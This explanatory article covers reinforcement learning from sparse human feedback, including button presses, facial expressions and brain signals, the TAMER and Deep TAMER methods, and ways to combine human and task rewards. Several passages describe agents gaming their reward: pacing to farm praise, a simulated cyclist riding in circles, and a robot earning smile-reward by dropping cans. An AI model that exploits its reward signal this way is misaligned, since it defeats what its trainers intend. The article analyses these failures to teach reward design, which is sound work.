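# Learning reward from sparse human feedback, facial expressions and other non-preference signals

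## What it means to learn a task from human reactions

Learning from human reactions is a part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, but for many tasks that rule is hard to get right. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) give the example of a robot that is rewarded for cleaning and dirties the room on purpose so that it can clean again. Alternatively, a person can supply the reward, or evidence about it, by reacting to what the agent does. The reaction may be a press of a "good" or "bad" button, a facial expression, a brain signal, a glance, a word, a touch or a one-click rating.

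Learning from human reactions goes back at least to Cobot, a program in an online text world that Isbell and colleagues described in 2001. Cobot changed its remarks according to "reward" and "punish" commands that users typed. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the first software agent to learn from both. Today, human feedback is best known for its use in training language models, where people mostly pick the better of two outputs. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and argue that such comparisons are a very limited way for people to tell a machine what they want.

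### One observer, five signals

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple experiment in which a robot arm was meant to move aluminium cans from a table into a recycling bin. A can in the bin scored +2, any other object scored −1, and everything else the arm did scored 0. Fourteen people each watched seven runs of under 20 seconds. Their pay rose by two dollars for each can and fell by one for each wrong object, so they had a reason to care about the result. The researchers filmed them and told them only that the recording was for research. Nobody asked them to teach the robot anything, and the arm was replaying preset motions.

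Now add some equipment that the experiment did not have. Suppose the gripper closes on the wrong object while the person watching also holds two buttons, wears electrodes on her scalp, faces an eye tracker and sits within reach of the arm. She may produce any of the following:

- a press of the "bad" button, which is clear in its meaning but late by however long she takes to decide;
- a smile, which could mean amusement or frustration as easily as satisfaction;
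- an error-related potential (ErrP), a brain response to a perceived error, with a negative peak at the scalp after roughly 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500;
- a glance at the can that the arm should have taken, which shows where her attention went and gives no verdict;
- a push on the arm towards that can, which carries a correction.

Researchers have tried to train agents on all of these. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded brain responses as the reward for a simulated robot arm, which performed about as well as an arm trained on frequent, hand-written rewards.

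### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has terms for what such a signal might be evidence of. A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the objects and the arm. An *action*, a, is what the agent does next. The *task reward* is the number that scores each step by the measure the person cares about, here +2, −1 or 0. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A beginner's policy might be to grasp the can half the time and the wrong object the other half.

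Reward often arrives later than the choice that earned it. Suppose that one delivery takes three steps (grasp, carry, release) and that only the release scores. *Discounting* shrinks a later reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The sum that the agent tries to maximise, its *return*, is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, grasping the can leads to a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. With γ = 0, the return is 0 because only the immediate reward counts.

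The *value of an action*, Q(s,a), is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The *value of a state*, V(s), is the return to expect from s if the policy makes the choice, so it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in that state. The table shows advantages just before the grasp, under a beginner's policy and a more practised one.

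| | Grasps the can 50% of the time | Grasps the can 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, grasp can) | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Q(s, grasp wrong object) | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| V(s) | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| A(s, grasp can) | +1.22 | +0.24 |
| A(s, grasp wrong object) | −1.22 | −2.19 |

The task and the Q-values are the same in both columns, but the advantage of the correct grasp falls by four-fifths as the robot improves, because a correct grasp is now expected.

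A person who signals "good" could be reporting any of these quantities. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) group methods by whether they treat the signal as a label marking the action as right, a reward, or an advantage. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats it as a reward; the agent predicts the person's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats the feedback as the advantage of the agent's last action.

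### Explicit and implicit feedback

A *trainer* watches an agent and deliberately sends it approval or disapproval. An *observer*, like the people in front of the can-sorting arm, watches and reacts without intending to teach. Feedback that a person gives on purpose is *explicit*, and a reaction not meant to teach is *implicit*.

The two kinds of reaction differ in whether the person intends them as feedback, and the same sensor can record both. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train a character in a version of Super Mario Bros by pressing keys, while a camera recorded each visitor's face. They told some of the visitors that their expressions would also train the character, although only the keys did. Those visitors, who had a reason to use their faces as feedback, tended to exaggerate their expressions, and a program could guess from their faces which key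 they had pressed more accurately than it could for the other visitors.

The literature does not use "explicit" and "implicit" consistently. Metz and colleagues call a button press explicit because a program can use it directly, and speech and gestures implicit, even when they are intentional, because a model has to interpret them first. They treat intention as a separate dimension. Poole and Lee reserve "implicit" for social cues such as facial expression and tone of voice, and call brain signals and heart rate "intrinsic" feedback. Sorting signals by intention seems more useful for learning, because a person who means to teach will adjust her signals to the learner, while a person who is only watching has no such purpose.

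Most of the signals above are *evaluative feedback*, which indicates how good recent behaviour was without showing or naming the right behaviour. In a *demonstration*, the person does the task herself and the agent copies her. Each demonstration gives the agent far more information, but the person has to be able to do the task. With evaluative feedback, Zhang and colleagues point out, she only has to be a good judge of it, and they cite an agent that outperformed the people who trained it. However, "bad" only rules out one grasp and doesn't indicate which of the other objects to take.

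A *preference signal* is a choice between two or more behaviours shown side by side, often in video clips a second or two long. It shows which behaviour the person prefers, but not whether any of them was good. Glances and pushes fit these categories less well. Metz and colleagues class physical corrections as instruction, and group gaze with facial expressions and ErrPs as signals that people can give without intending to.

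### What "sparse" means

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward is sparse if it is zero at nearly every step. The can-sorting arm received a motor command every 25 milliseconds, so a run could contain close to 800 commands, but the arm got a nonzero reward at most once per run.

Human feedback is sparse because people give few signals, at irregular times, and about few of the steps. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) object that earlier researchers sometimes assumed people would give exact numerical scores instantly, at every step, for as long as training lasts. They describe a more realistic person who can say only "good" or "bad", responds late, misses many of the occasions that deserve a comment, and eventually stops giving feedback. If a camera records her facial expressions instead of her pressing a button, the software will also misread some of her reactions.

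People also tend to give less feedback as training goes on. Li and colleagues cite several TAMER experiments in which people gave a lot of feedback early on and very little afterwards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same decline and adds that the feedback becomes less positive over time, though it cites another finding that people give more praise when they notice the agent improving. These last two findings suggest different trends, so probably no single curve describes how people's feedback changes.

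According to Zhang and colleagues, learning from preferences can work with human feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But in that setting, the system chooses which clips to ask about. When people press a button or frown whenever they feel like it, they select which steps get feedback, and those steps are not a random sample. Metz and colleagues warn that a learner should take this selection into account.

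### From event to learner

Between something happening on the table and a change in the robot's policy lies a chain of six links, and each can lose information.

1. **An event happens.** The person sees one event ("it took the wrong thing") where the agent's log holds hundreds of separate motor commands.
2. **The person notices and judges it.** She may be looking elsewhere, or may misunderstand what the robot is supposed to do.
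3. **The judgement shows, or it does not.** She can disapprove and keep a straight face.
4. **A sensor records it.** A hand or a phone in front of her face hides the expression from the camera.
5. **A decoder reads it.** Software can mistake a grin of exasperation for approval, which turns the verdict upside down.
6. **A learner uses it.** The learner can credit the wrong action, or take an advantage for a reward.

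Every method has to work backwards from the signal to the event that caused it. Cui and colleagues formalise this as maximising a reward function hidden inside the person, with her reactions as the only evidence of it.

How much is lost depends greatly on the setting. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), a pair of laboratory studies, all but two of 28 participants reacted visibly to a robot's errors, on average within a second of the perceived start of the error. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. People reacted to 42 of 43 errors, but the average delay was 18.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.6, which suggests many fairly prompt reactions and a few extremely late ones. Some of the difference in delay may also come from how each study determined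 when an error began.

The hallway study has examples for several of the links. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already described constant attention from a human teacher as burdensome and sometimes unrealistic. In 38% of the hallway interactions, people were using their phones, which often also blocked the view of their faces. The robot gripped cups tightly and stacked two together by design, but some customers reacted as if these were mistakes. Groups volunteered spoken details on 96% of the errors they encountered, compared with 15% for people on their own, but they also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.1.

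Feedback can be worse than no feedback when an agent credits it to the wrong action. Arakawa and colleagues found in simulations that feedback arriving at most two steps late could harm agents that treated it as immediate.

### Which event, what verdict, and for how long

Metz and colleagues describe decoding feedback as translating a raw measurement into a target and a value. The target is the stretch of behaviour that the signal refers to, and the value is what the signal indicates about that behaviour. A method can get one right and the other wrong.

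Working out which event a signal refers to is called *credit assignment*. In a driving game that Cui and colleagues used alongside the can-sorting task, facial and head reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, since people also react to what they see coming. The sorting arm would receive about 250 motor commands in a window that long.

A button's label shows whether a press marks an event as good or bad, but a facial expression doesn't make this clear. In the driving game, smiles were among the most common reactions, and they did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Stiber and colleagues saw people smile at 60% of the coffee robot's errors, and also saw smiles outside the errors in 62% of all interactions, so a smile alone gives almost no indication of whether something has gone wrong.

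The meaning of a human reaction can change once an agent trains on it, because both the person and the agent change their behavior. The paper that introduced COACH, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), describes trainers who gradually praise a good action less as the agent adopts it, much as the advantage of the correct grasp shrinks in the table above. An agent that treated the fading praise as a falling reward could abandon the action it had just learned. Cui and colleagues add that people who find out that a system adapts to their reactions may start to react for its benefit, which turns implicit feedback into explicit feedback. Training also pushes the agent towards whatever produces the signal. If observers smile at a dropped can as readily as at a sorted one, a robot rewarded for smiles will get as much reward from dropping cans as from sorting them.

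## Learning from button presses: the TAMER method

A button press is the least ambiguous of these signals. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) tested whether people could teach an agent using only two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Their method, TAMER, first appeared in a 2008 conference paper. It ignores the task reward even where one exists, so the trainer alone decides what behaviour is good. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first methods to resemble the way developers now train language models. In both, people score behaviour, a model learns to predict the scores, and the predictions shape what the agent does.

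### A press as a label

An ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out which of its past actions earned a reward. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) gives the example of a chess program that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The program learns nothing about its twelfth move until the game is over, and then it has to divide the credit among all its moves. A person watching the game has some idea of where the move leads and can object to it immediately.

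TAMER relies on the trainer to weigh an action's long-term effects, so the agent doesn't need to compute them from a discounted sum of rewards. In the can-sorting example, a grasp was worth nothing with γ = 0. But a trainer will press "good" when she sees the gripper close on the can, so an agent that predicts her presses will value the grasp without considering future rewards.

Knox and Stone write the trainer's judgement as a function H(s,a), the feedback she would give for action a in state s. The agent cannot observe H directly, so it learns an estimate, Ĥ(s,a), from her occasional button presses. It does this by *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the answer. Here each example is a state and an action, and the label is the press. The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

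Ĥ can be badly wrong about the size of the feedback and still produce the right behaviour, as long as it puts the actions in the right order:

Ĥ(s,a₁) > Ĥ(s,a₂) exactly when H(s,a₁) > H(s,a₂)

A major reason TAMER can learn from so few presses is that its agent only has to rank a handful of actions in each state. It can therefore choose good actions long before its predictions are accurate.

The argument requires a trainer who is watching, understands the task well enough to foresee consequences, and responds soon after the action. Knox and Stone also suspected that H changes over time, because people expect more of an agent as it improves. They therefore recommended learning algorithms that update continually and can follow such changes.

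### The loop

A basic TAMER agent repeats the following steps for as long as it runs.

1. It adds up the presses since its last action into a single number, h. Several presses of the same key make the feedback stronger.
2. If h is not zero, it calculates an error, h − Ĥ(s,a), where s and a are the previous state and action. If h is zero, it skips to step 4.
3. It adjusts the model to shrink the error. In the 2009 experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe the state and action, and each weight moved in proportion to the error, its feature and a small constant called the step size.
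4. It observes the new state.
5. It predicts the feedback for every action available there and picks the action with the highest prediction.
6. It stores the features of that action, carries it out and waits for the next time step.

Suppose the sorting arm starts with a prediction of 0 for both the can and the wrong object, and grasps the wrong object. The trainer presses "bad", so h = −1 and the error is −1. Knox and Stone suggest step sizes up to 0.01 in their online supplement. With a step size of 0.01 and one feature for each kind of grasp, the prediction for the wrong object falls to −0.01. This is still far from −1, but it is below the can's 0, so the arm will take the can next time.

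Step 5 is *greedy*, meaning that the agent always takes the action with the highest prediction and never experiments at random. Reinforcement learners usually need some random experimenting to find better actions. In TAMER, the trainer instead gets the agent to try other actions by pressing "bad" until one of them has the highest prediction. She can only do this if she knows that a better action exists. If the arm picks up cans awkwardly and she praises it, the prediction for the awkward grasp rises above 0, and the arm may never try a neater grasp whose prediction is still 0. Knox and Stone accept that an agent needs a less greedy rule when the trainer is unaware of some actions or doesn't know their value.

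In code, TAMER differs little from an ordinary reinforcement learner. The supplement explains how to convert Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns Q-values from the task reward, into TAMER. The programmer sets γ to 0, makes action selection greedy, replaces the reward with h, skips the update when h is 0, removes the mechanism that passes reward back to earlier steps, and considers a smaller step size.

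### Dividing a press among several actions

The loop above credits every press to the latest action. That works if the agent acts every few seconds, but people can't respond to individual actions when the agent takes several per second. By the time the trainer presses the key, the agent has already taken other actions.

Knox and Stone handle this with probabilities. They assume that the trainer aims each press at one time step, and that her delay follows a known distribution with density f. The credit for a step is the probability that the press was meant for it. For a step that started t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it,

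credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₀ to t₁

The credits add up to 1. The density is always zero below 0.2 seconds, since nobody responds faster than that.

In one of the 2009 tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the four latest steps get these credits:

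| Step | Seconds before the press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| One before | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Two before | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |
| Three before | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |

The agent then compares h with the credit-weighted average of its predictions. If it predicted 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2 for the three steps with credit, the average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 − 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.1. A single press of "good" (h = 1) therefore gives an error of 0.9. The agent uses this error to adjust its weights, averaging the three steps' features with the same credits.

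Some of that credit will inevitably go to actions the trainer didn't have in mind. Knox and Stone expect this to do little harm, because only recent actions receive credit, and over many presses the actions that deserve praise should receive more of it. Each action receives less credit when the agent acts faster. The can-sorting arm received a command every 25 milliseconds, so the same distribution would spread one press over 16 commands, giving each 0.0625 of the credit.

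The model does not account for a button press that comes before the action it is meant to reward. In the supplement, Knox and Stone tell trainers not to reward an anticipated action before it happens.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

The 2009 experiments used a slow task and a fast one. In Tetris, the slow task, an action was the final placement of a falling piece. The agent took less than one action per second, so each press could refer to a single placement. Nine people trained agents, with instructions to judge a placement while the next piece was falling and to praise heavily whenever the agent finally did something they had been waiting for. The AI students and postdocs among them competed for a prize of vodka or a meal.

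By their third game, the agents were clearing 65.89 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compare this with published results for other learning programs:

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at its peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
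| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than any of the other methods, but the best of those eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. The comparison slightly overstates TAMER's early performance, because the trainers had two practice runs and the figures come from their third. It may also understate how well TAMER could eventually do, because most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, when they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further. Still, a person probably couldn't train an agent to clear half a million lines with two keys, because they can't see which of two good placements is slightly better over a game that long.

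Mountain Car was the fast task, with an action every 150 milliseconds. A car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top of one. The task reward is −1 per step, so a good policy reaches the top in few steps. Nineteen people drove the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like. Each then trained three agents for 20 episodes (attempts at the hill), and the first agent counted as practice.

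Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two Sarsa(λ) agents, which they had tuned to do well over 3 and 20 episodes respectively. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and performed about as well after that. Over all 20 episodes, TAMER had the best total.

Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode Sarsa agent. Knox and Stone chose the best and worst trainers using the results of these same runs, so some of the gap is probably luck. Technical background doesn't seem to explain it, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

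Knox and Stone tuned each Sarsa agent by changing one setting at a time and testing the result, for 50 or more rounds. A programmer facing a new task would have to run those trials first, so TAMER's early lead is more useful in practice than the learning curves suggest.

### Deep TAMER

The 2009 agents needed features that a programmer had chosen for the task. An agent that works from a camera or a game screen gets raw pixels instead, and a weighted sum of pixels predicts approval poorly. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, with the last two screens (51,200 numbers) as input.

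A network that size has too many parameters to learn from a few hundred presses, so Warnell and colleagues trained part of it beforehand, without human feedback. They let an agent play at random and used the resulting screens to train an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. The autoencoder learned to compress the two screens into 100 numbers. During the session with the trainer, only the small network that turned those numbers into predictions had to learn.

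They also changed how the agent learns from a press. TAMER compares the press with the weighted average of the predictions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately:

TAMER: (h − Σ wᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ))²

Deep TAMER: wᵢ (Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ) − h)², for each step i

The weights wᵢ are the credits from the delay model. Suppose two steps have a credit of 0.5 each, the predictions are 2 and 0, and the trainer presses "good" once. The average prediction is 1, which matches the feedback, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER computes an error of 1 on each step, so it lowers the first prediction and raises the second. Warnell and colleagues think this is closer to what people mean, because people judge individual actions rather than averages.

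Finally, Deep TAMER stores every press, along with the steps it might refer to, in a *feedback replay buffer*. Trainers pressed a button about once every 25 steps. The agent learned from each press as it arrived, and from a batch of stored presses every 10 steps, so a typical stretch of 100 steps had four presses and about fourteen updates.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. After 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average. By the end, six agents had beaten their own trainers and the other three had matched them. Two games is not much practice for a human player, but the agents also passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. The original TAMER, with nine trainers of its own, learned nothing useful from the same screens in 15 minutes. Two standard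 deep reinforcement learning algorithms also learned nothing useful in that time, and they fail at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game gives so little reward along the way.

The choice of delay distribution affected the results. Warnell and colleagues compared a uniform delay that extended to 4 seconds with one of the shapes suggested in 2009, a gamma distribution that peaks at a fraction of a second. Agents trained with the uniform distribution performed better (nine trainers against eight). In Bowling, people tended to wait to give feedback until they saw how many pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin. The uniform distribution assigns just over half of the credit to that interval, compared with around 1% for the gamma distribution.

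This also weakens the argument behind TAMER, which assumes that trainers foresee the effect of an action and judge it at once. In Bowling they waited for the outcome, so their feedback came late, much like an ordinary reward. TAMER still worked because the outcome came within 4 seconds, with few decisions in between. If the pins had taken a minute to fall, no delay distribution would have separated the throw from everything that came after it.

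### Adding a task reward

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as *reward replacement*, because the agent maximises predicted human feedback instead of the task reward. This wastes information when a programmer has already written a good task reward. Knox and Stone describe the two signals as complementary. Human feedback is rich in information but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and settle for suboptimal behaviour. The task reward contains little information, but it is flawless by definition because it determines what counts as optimal.

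In 2010 they tested eight ways to combine the two in Mountain Car. They took trained models Ĥ from two of the 19 trainers, one whose agent had performed near the middle of the group and one whose agent had performed best, and used each to guide a Sarsa(λ) agent over 500 episodes. Four of the combinations did well. Here β sets how much the human model counts:

- **Reward shaping** adds the predicted feedback to the reward: R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a).
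- **Q augmentation** adds it to the Q-value, both when the agent chooses and when it learns: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a).
- **Action biasing** makes the same addition, but only when the agent chooses an action.
- **Control sharing** lets the TAMER agent choose the action with probability β, and otherwise leaves the choice to Sarsa.

Action biasing performed best overall. Its β shrank by 2% after every episode, so the trainer's influence halved about every 34 episodes and had nearly disappeared by the end. The trainer pushes the agent towards sensible behaviour early on, and the task reward corrects her mistakes later. With the typical trainer's model, several combinations beat both Sarsa alone and TAMER alone. Most of the successful ones also finished at a performance level that Sarsa alone did not reach in 1,000 episodes.

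Knox and Stone tried using Ĥ to rate states, scoring each state by the highest feedback Ĥ predicted for any action there. This had hardly any effect. They suggest that people's button presses mostly carry information about which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. Another possible explanation they mention is that the trainers had adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which states are better.

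In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the test with the four best methods and added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep an upright pole balanced. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks and worked over a wider range of β. Q augmentation came next, and reward shaping was the weakest, with no significant effect on cart pole, even though most researchers had proposed adding human feedback to the reward. Knox and Stone explain that the methods did better the more directly they affected the agent's choices, and worse the more they interfered with what it learned from experience. Reward shaping guides the agent only by distorting the reward, which also distorts the Q-values.

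In their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone also let the trainer step in while reinforcement learning was under way. This requires β to vary. If the trainer has just corrected the car's behaviour at the bottom of the valley, her model should have a lot of influence there and little on the hilltop, where she has given no feedback. Knox and Stone tracked how recently she had given feedback in similar situations and reduced her influence as that feedback aged. The agents did better than Sarsa alone in every condition, but each condition had only three runs, and the trainer was one of the two authors. Arakawa and colleagues later built a similar combination with neural networks, called DQN-TAMER. It trains a task-reward agent and a TAMER agent in parallel and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, acts on a weighted average of their policies.

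### Real-time feedback since 2024

Until recently, most experiments with real-time feedback had fewer than ten trainers, and often the trainers were the researchers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm. Instead of pressing keys, the trainers moved a mouse over a scale from bad to good while watching. The agent got a number between −1 and 1 at every step, so the feedback was no longer sparse, though it was still only a score.

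GUIDE adds the score to the task reward and trains on the total with an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm. To allow for reaction time, it shifts all the feedback back by a fixed 1 or 2 seconds, which the researchers chose after trying the tasks themselves. A second network learns to imitate the trainer and takes over from her after 10 minutes.

The tasks were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek, in which the agent chases a hider. In Bowling, human feedback made little difference. In the other two games, agents with human feedback succeeded up to 30% more often than the same algorithm without it, and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, they were up to 40 percentage points ahead of an updated version of Deep TAMER.

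It isn't clear how much of that lead comes from the mouse, because the GUIDE agents also got the task reward, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from human feedback. GUIDE's success is also hard to reconcile with the 2012 result, because it adds the two signals together, the method that did worst on Mountain Car and cart pole. Perhaps addition does less harm when the trainer scores every step and the task reward provides almost no information until the agent finds the treasure. Zhang, Ji and colleagues did not test action biasing, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have done better.

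As in 2009, some people were better trainers than others. Those who scored higher on tests of skills such as mentally rotating shapes trained better agents. The strength of this correlation is uncertain because the paper reports a coefficient of 7.522, and correlation coefficients can't exceed 1.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings of the same 50 people and found that they often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen think the trainers changed their standards during the session. A trainer might reward an agent for exploring the maze in the first few minutes, then mark it down for the same wandering once she expects it to head for the treasure. A network trained to predict her scores will settle on some average of the two that reflects neither standard.

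Their solution keeps only the order of the scores. They assume that a trainer's standards stay constant for 5 seconds, a window that contains ten short stretches of behaviour. They compare every pair of stretches, 45 in all, and mark the one with the higher score as preferred. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, they count as a tie. The pairs are then used to train a reward model, just as ordinary preferences would be, although the trainer never compared two stretches side by side. In another version, the models of all the trainers vote on each pair.

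Ji and Chen changed only the second phase of training, after the person has left. The individual version beat GUIDE's score-predicting network in this phase when the trainer's feedback was good. The voting version did well across trainers, and in the harder tasks it outperformed a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. So with enough people and some processing, real-time scores from untrained people can now do better than an expert's reward in a small video game. This is still far from practical for a home robot, because fifty people won't watch it for ten minutes each.

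But not all of the disagreement between scores and task reward is error. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded clips at their own pace, rather than scoring an agent as it learned. They also often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar task rewards, and the paper interprets this as evidence of preferences that the task reward does not capture.

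### A verdict without a reason

How much an agent can learn from feedback on a recent action depends on how many alternatives it had. Mountain Car has three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right or coast), so a press of "bad" leaves two. In the treasure hunt, the agent picks a point on the map to head for, and "bad" rules out only one of countless points. The agent has to guess how far the disapproval extends to nearby points, because the button press doesn't indicate this.

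The agent also doesn't learn why the trainer pressed the button. If the sorting arm grasps a dented can too hard and she presses "bad", she may be objecting to the force, the choice of can, or the time it took. The agent can only find out which by collecting presses in situations where one of these problems occurs without the others, which takes far more feedback than a one-sentence explanation would.

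In *CueLearner* (2025), the person picks from a short list of ways the action should have been different. This is about as easy as pressing a button, and it also tells the agent which way to change. But the person has to know what would have been better. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer will sometimes be sure that the agent did well or badly without being able to work out why. A trainer in that situation can still press a key but can't give advice.

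## What a press of approval or disapproval refers to

When a trainer gives the agent a number but can't explain her verdict, the agent's designer has to decide how to interpret the number. Suppose the sorting arm closes on a can and the trainer presses "good", so the feedback f is +1. Researchers have built learners on four interpretations of that press, and each leads to a different update.

| Interpretation | What the press changes |
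|---|---|
| A reward to accumulate | The estimated value of the action moves towards f plus the discounted value of the next state |
| A label on the action (TAMER) | The feedback predicted for the action moves towards f |
| Evidence that the action is the best one (Policy Shaping) | The probability that the action is optimal rises or falls |
| An advantage (COACH) | The action becomes more or less likely, in proportion to f |

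After a single press, all four favour the same grasp. They diverge over a longer session, as praise adds up or fades, or when the trainer starts to punish something she used to praise.

### Why praise makes a poor reward

The simplest approach is to give f to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the task reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, makes this update:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α (f + γV(s′))

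Here s′ is the next state and α is the step size. Because of the term γV(s′), the agent will accept a step that earns nothing if it leads to a state where the agent expects praise.

This causes trouble when trainers praise progress. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of Fido, a dog whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step towards the house. If Fido only wants biscuits, he should never go in, because he can keep walking back along the path to earn the same biscuits again. Ho and colleagues call this a *positive reward cycle*, and Knox and Stone call it a "positive circuit".

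Suppose the house is ten steps away, the task ends at the door, and γ = 0.99. Walking straight there, with +1 for each step, is worth 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹, or about 9.6. An endless loop that earned +1 at every step would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Even if the steps back earn nothing, pacing back and forth forever is worth about 50.

Punishing the steps back only works if the punishment is almost as large as the praise. When Fido is one step from the door, going in earns him 1. If he steps back first, returns and then goes in, he gets −p + 0.99 + 0.98, where p is the size of the punishment. Going straight in is better only if p is more than 0.97.

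Programmers have made the same mistake in hand-written rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Bahrpeyma, recounts a well-known case from 1998 in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of bonus that is safe to add to a task reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

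Φ is a fixed score for each state, such as its closeness to the goal. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel out except for a term that is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can't earn more from them by going in a loop than by taking any other route. To give feedback of this kind, a trainer would have to respond to each retreat with almost exactly as much disapproval as the praise she gave for the matching advance.

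In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone traced the loops to trainers' bias towards giving positive reward. They later tested two remedies in a longer series of experiments, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014).

One remedy is to discount the future heavily. If steps back earn nothing, the detour is worth γ + γ² from one step outside the door. Going straight in is worth 1, which is more than the detour only when γ is below about 0.62. Knox and Stone noticed that everyone who had trained agents on human reward had discounted more than usual, apparently without commenting on it. Programmers who write their own reward rarely set γ below 0.9, but projects with human trainers had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so praise expected a second later counted for only 13% of its value. TAMER sets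 γ to 0, which removes any incentive to loop.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer has to micromanage a short-sighted agent. She can't just praise Fido at the door and leave him to work out the route.

The other remedy keeps γ high and stops treating the goal as the end of the task. When Fido reaches the door, he starts again from the far end of the path, and the agent counts the praise from later walks as a consequence of finishing this one. Walking to the door over and over is now worth 100, while pacing up and down is still worth 50. Knox and Stone found that this change reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes solved it. With it, their algorithm VI-TAMER became the first to learn successfully from human reward while looking far ahead. VI-TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, then plans using those predictions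 as the reward.

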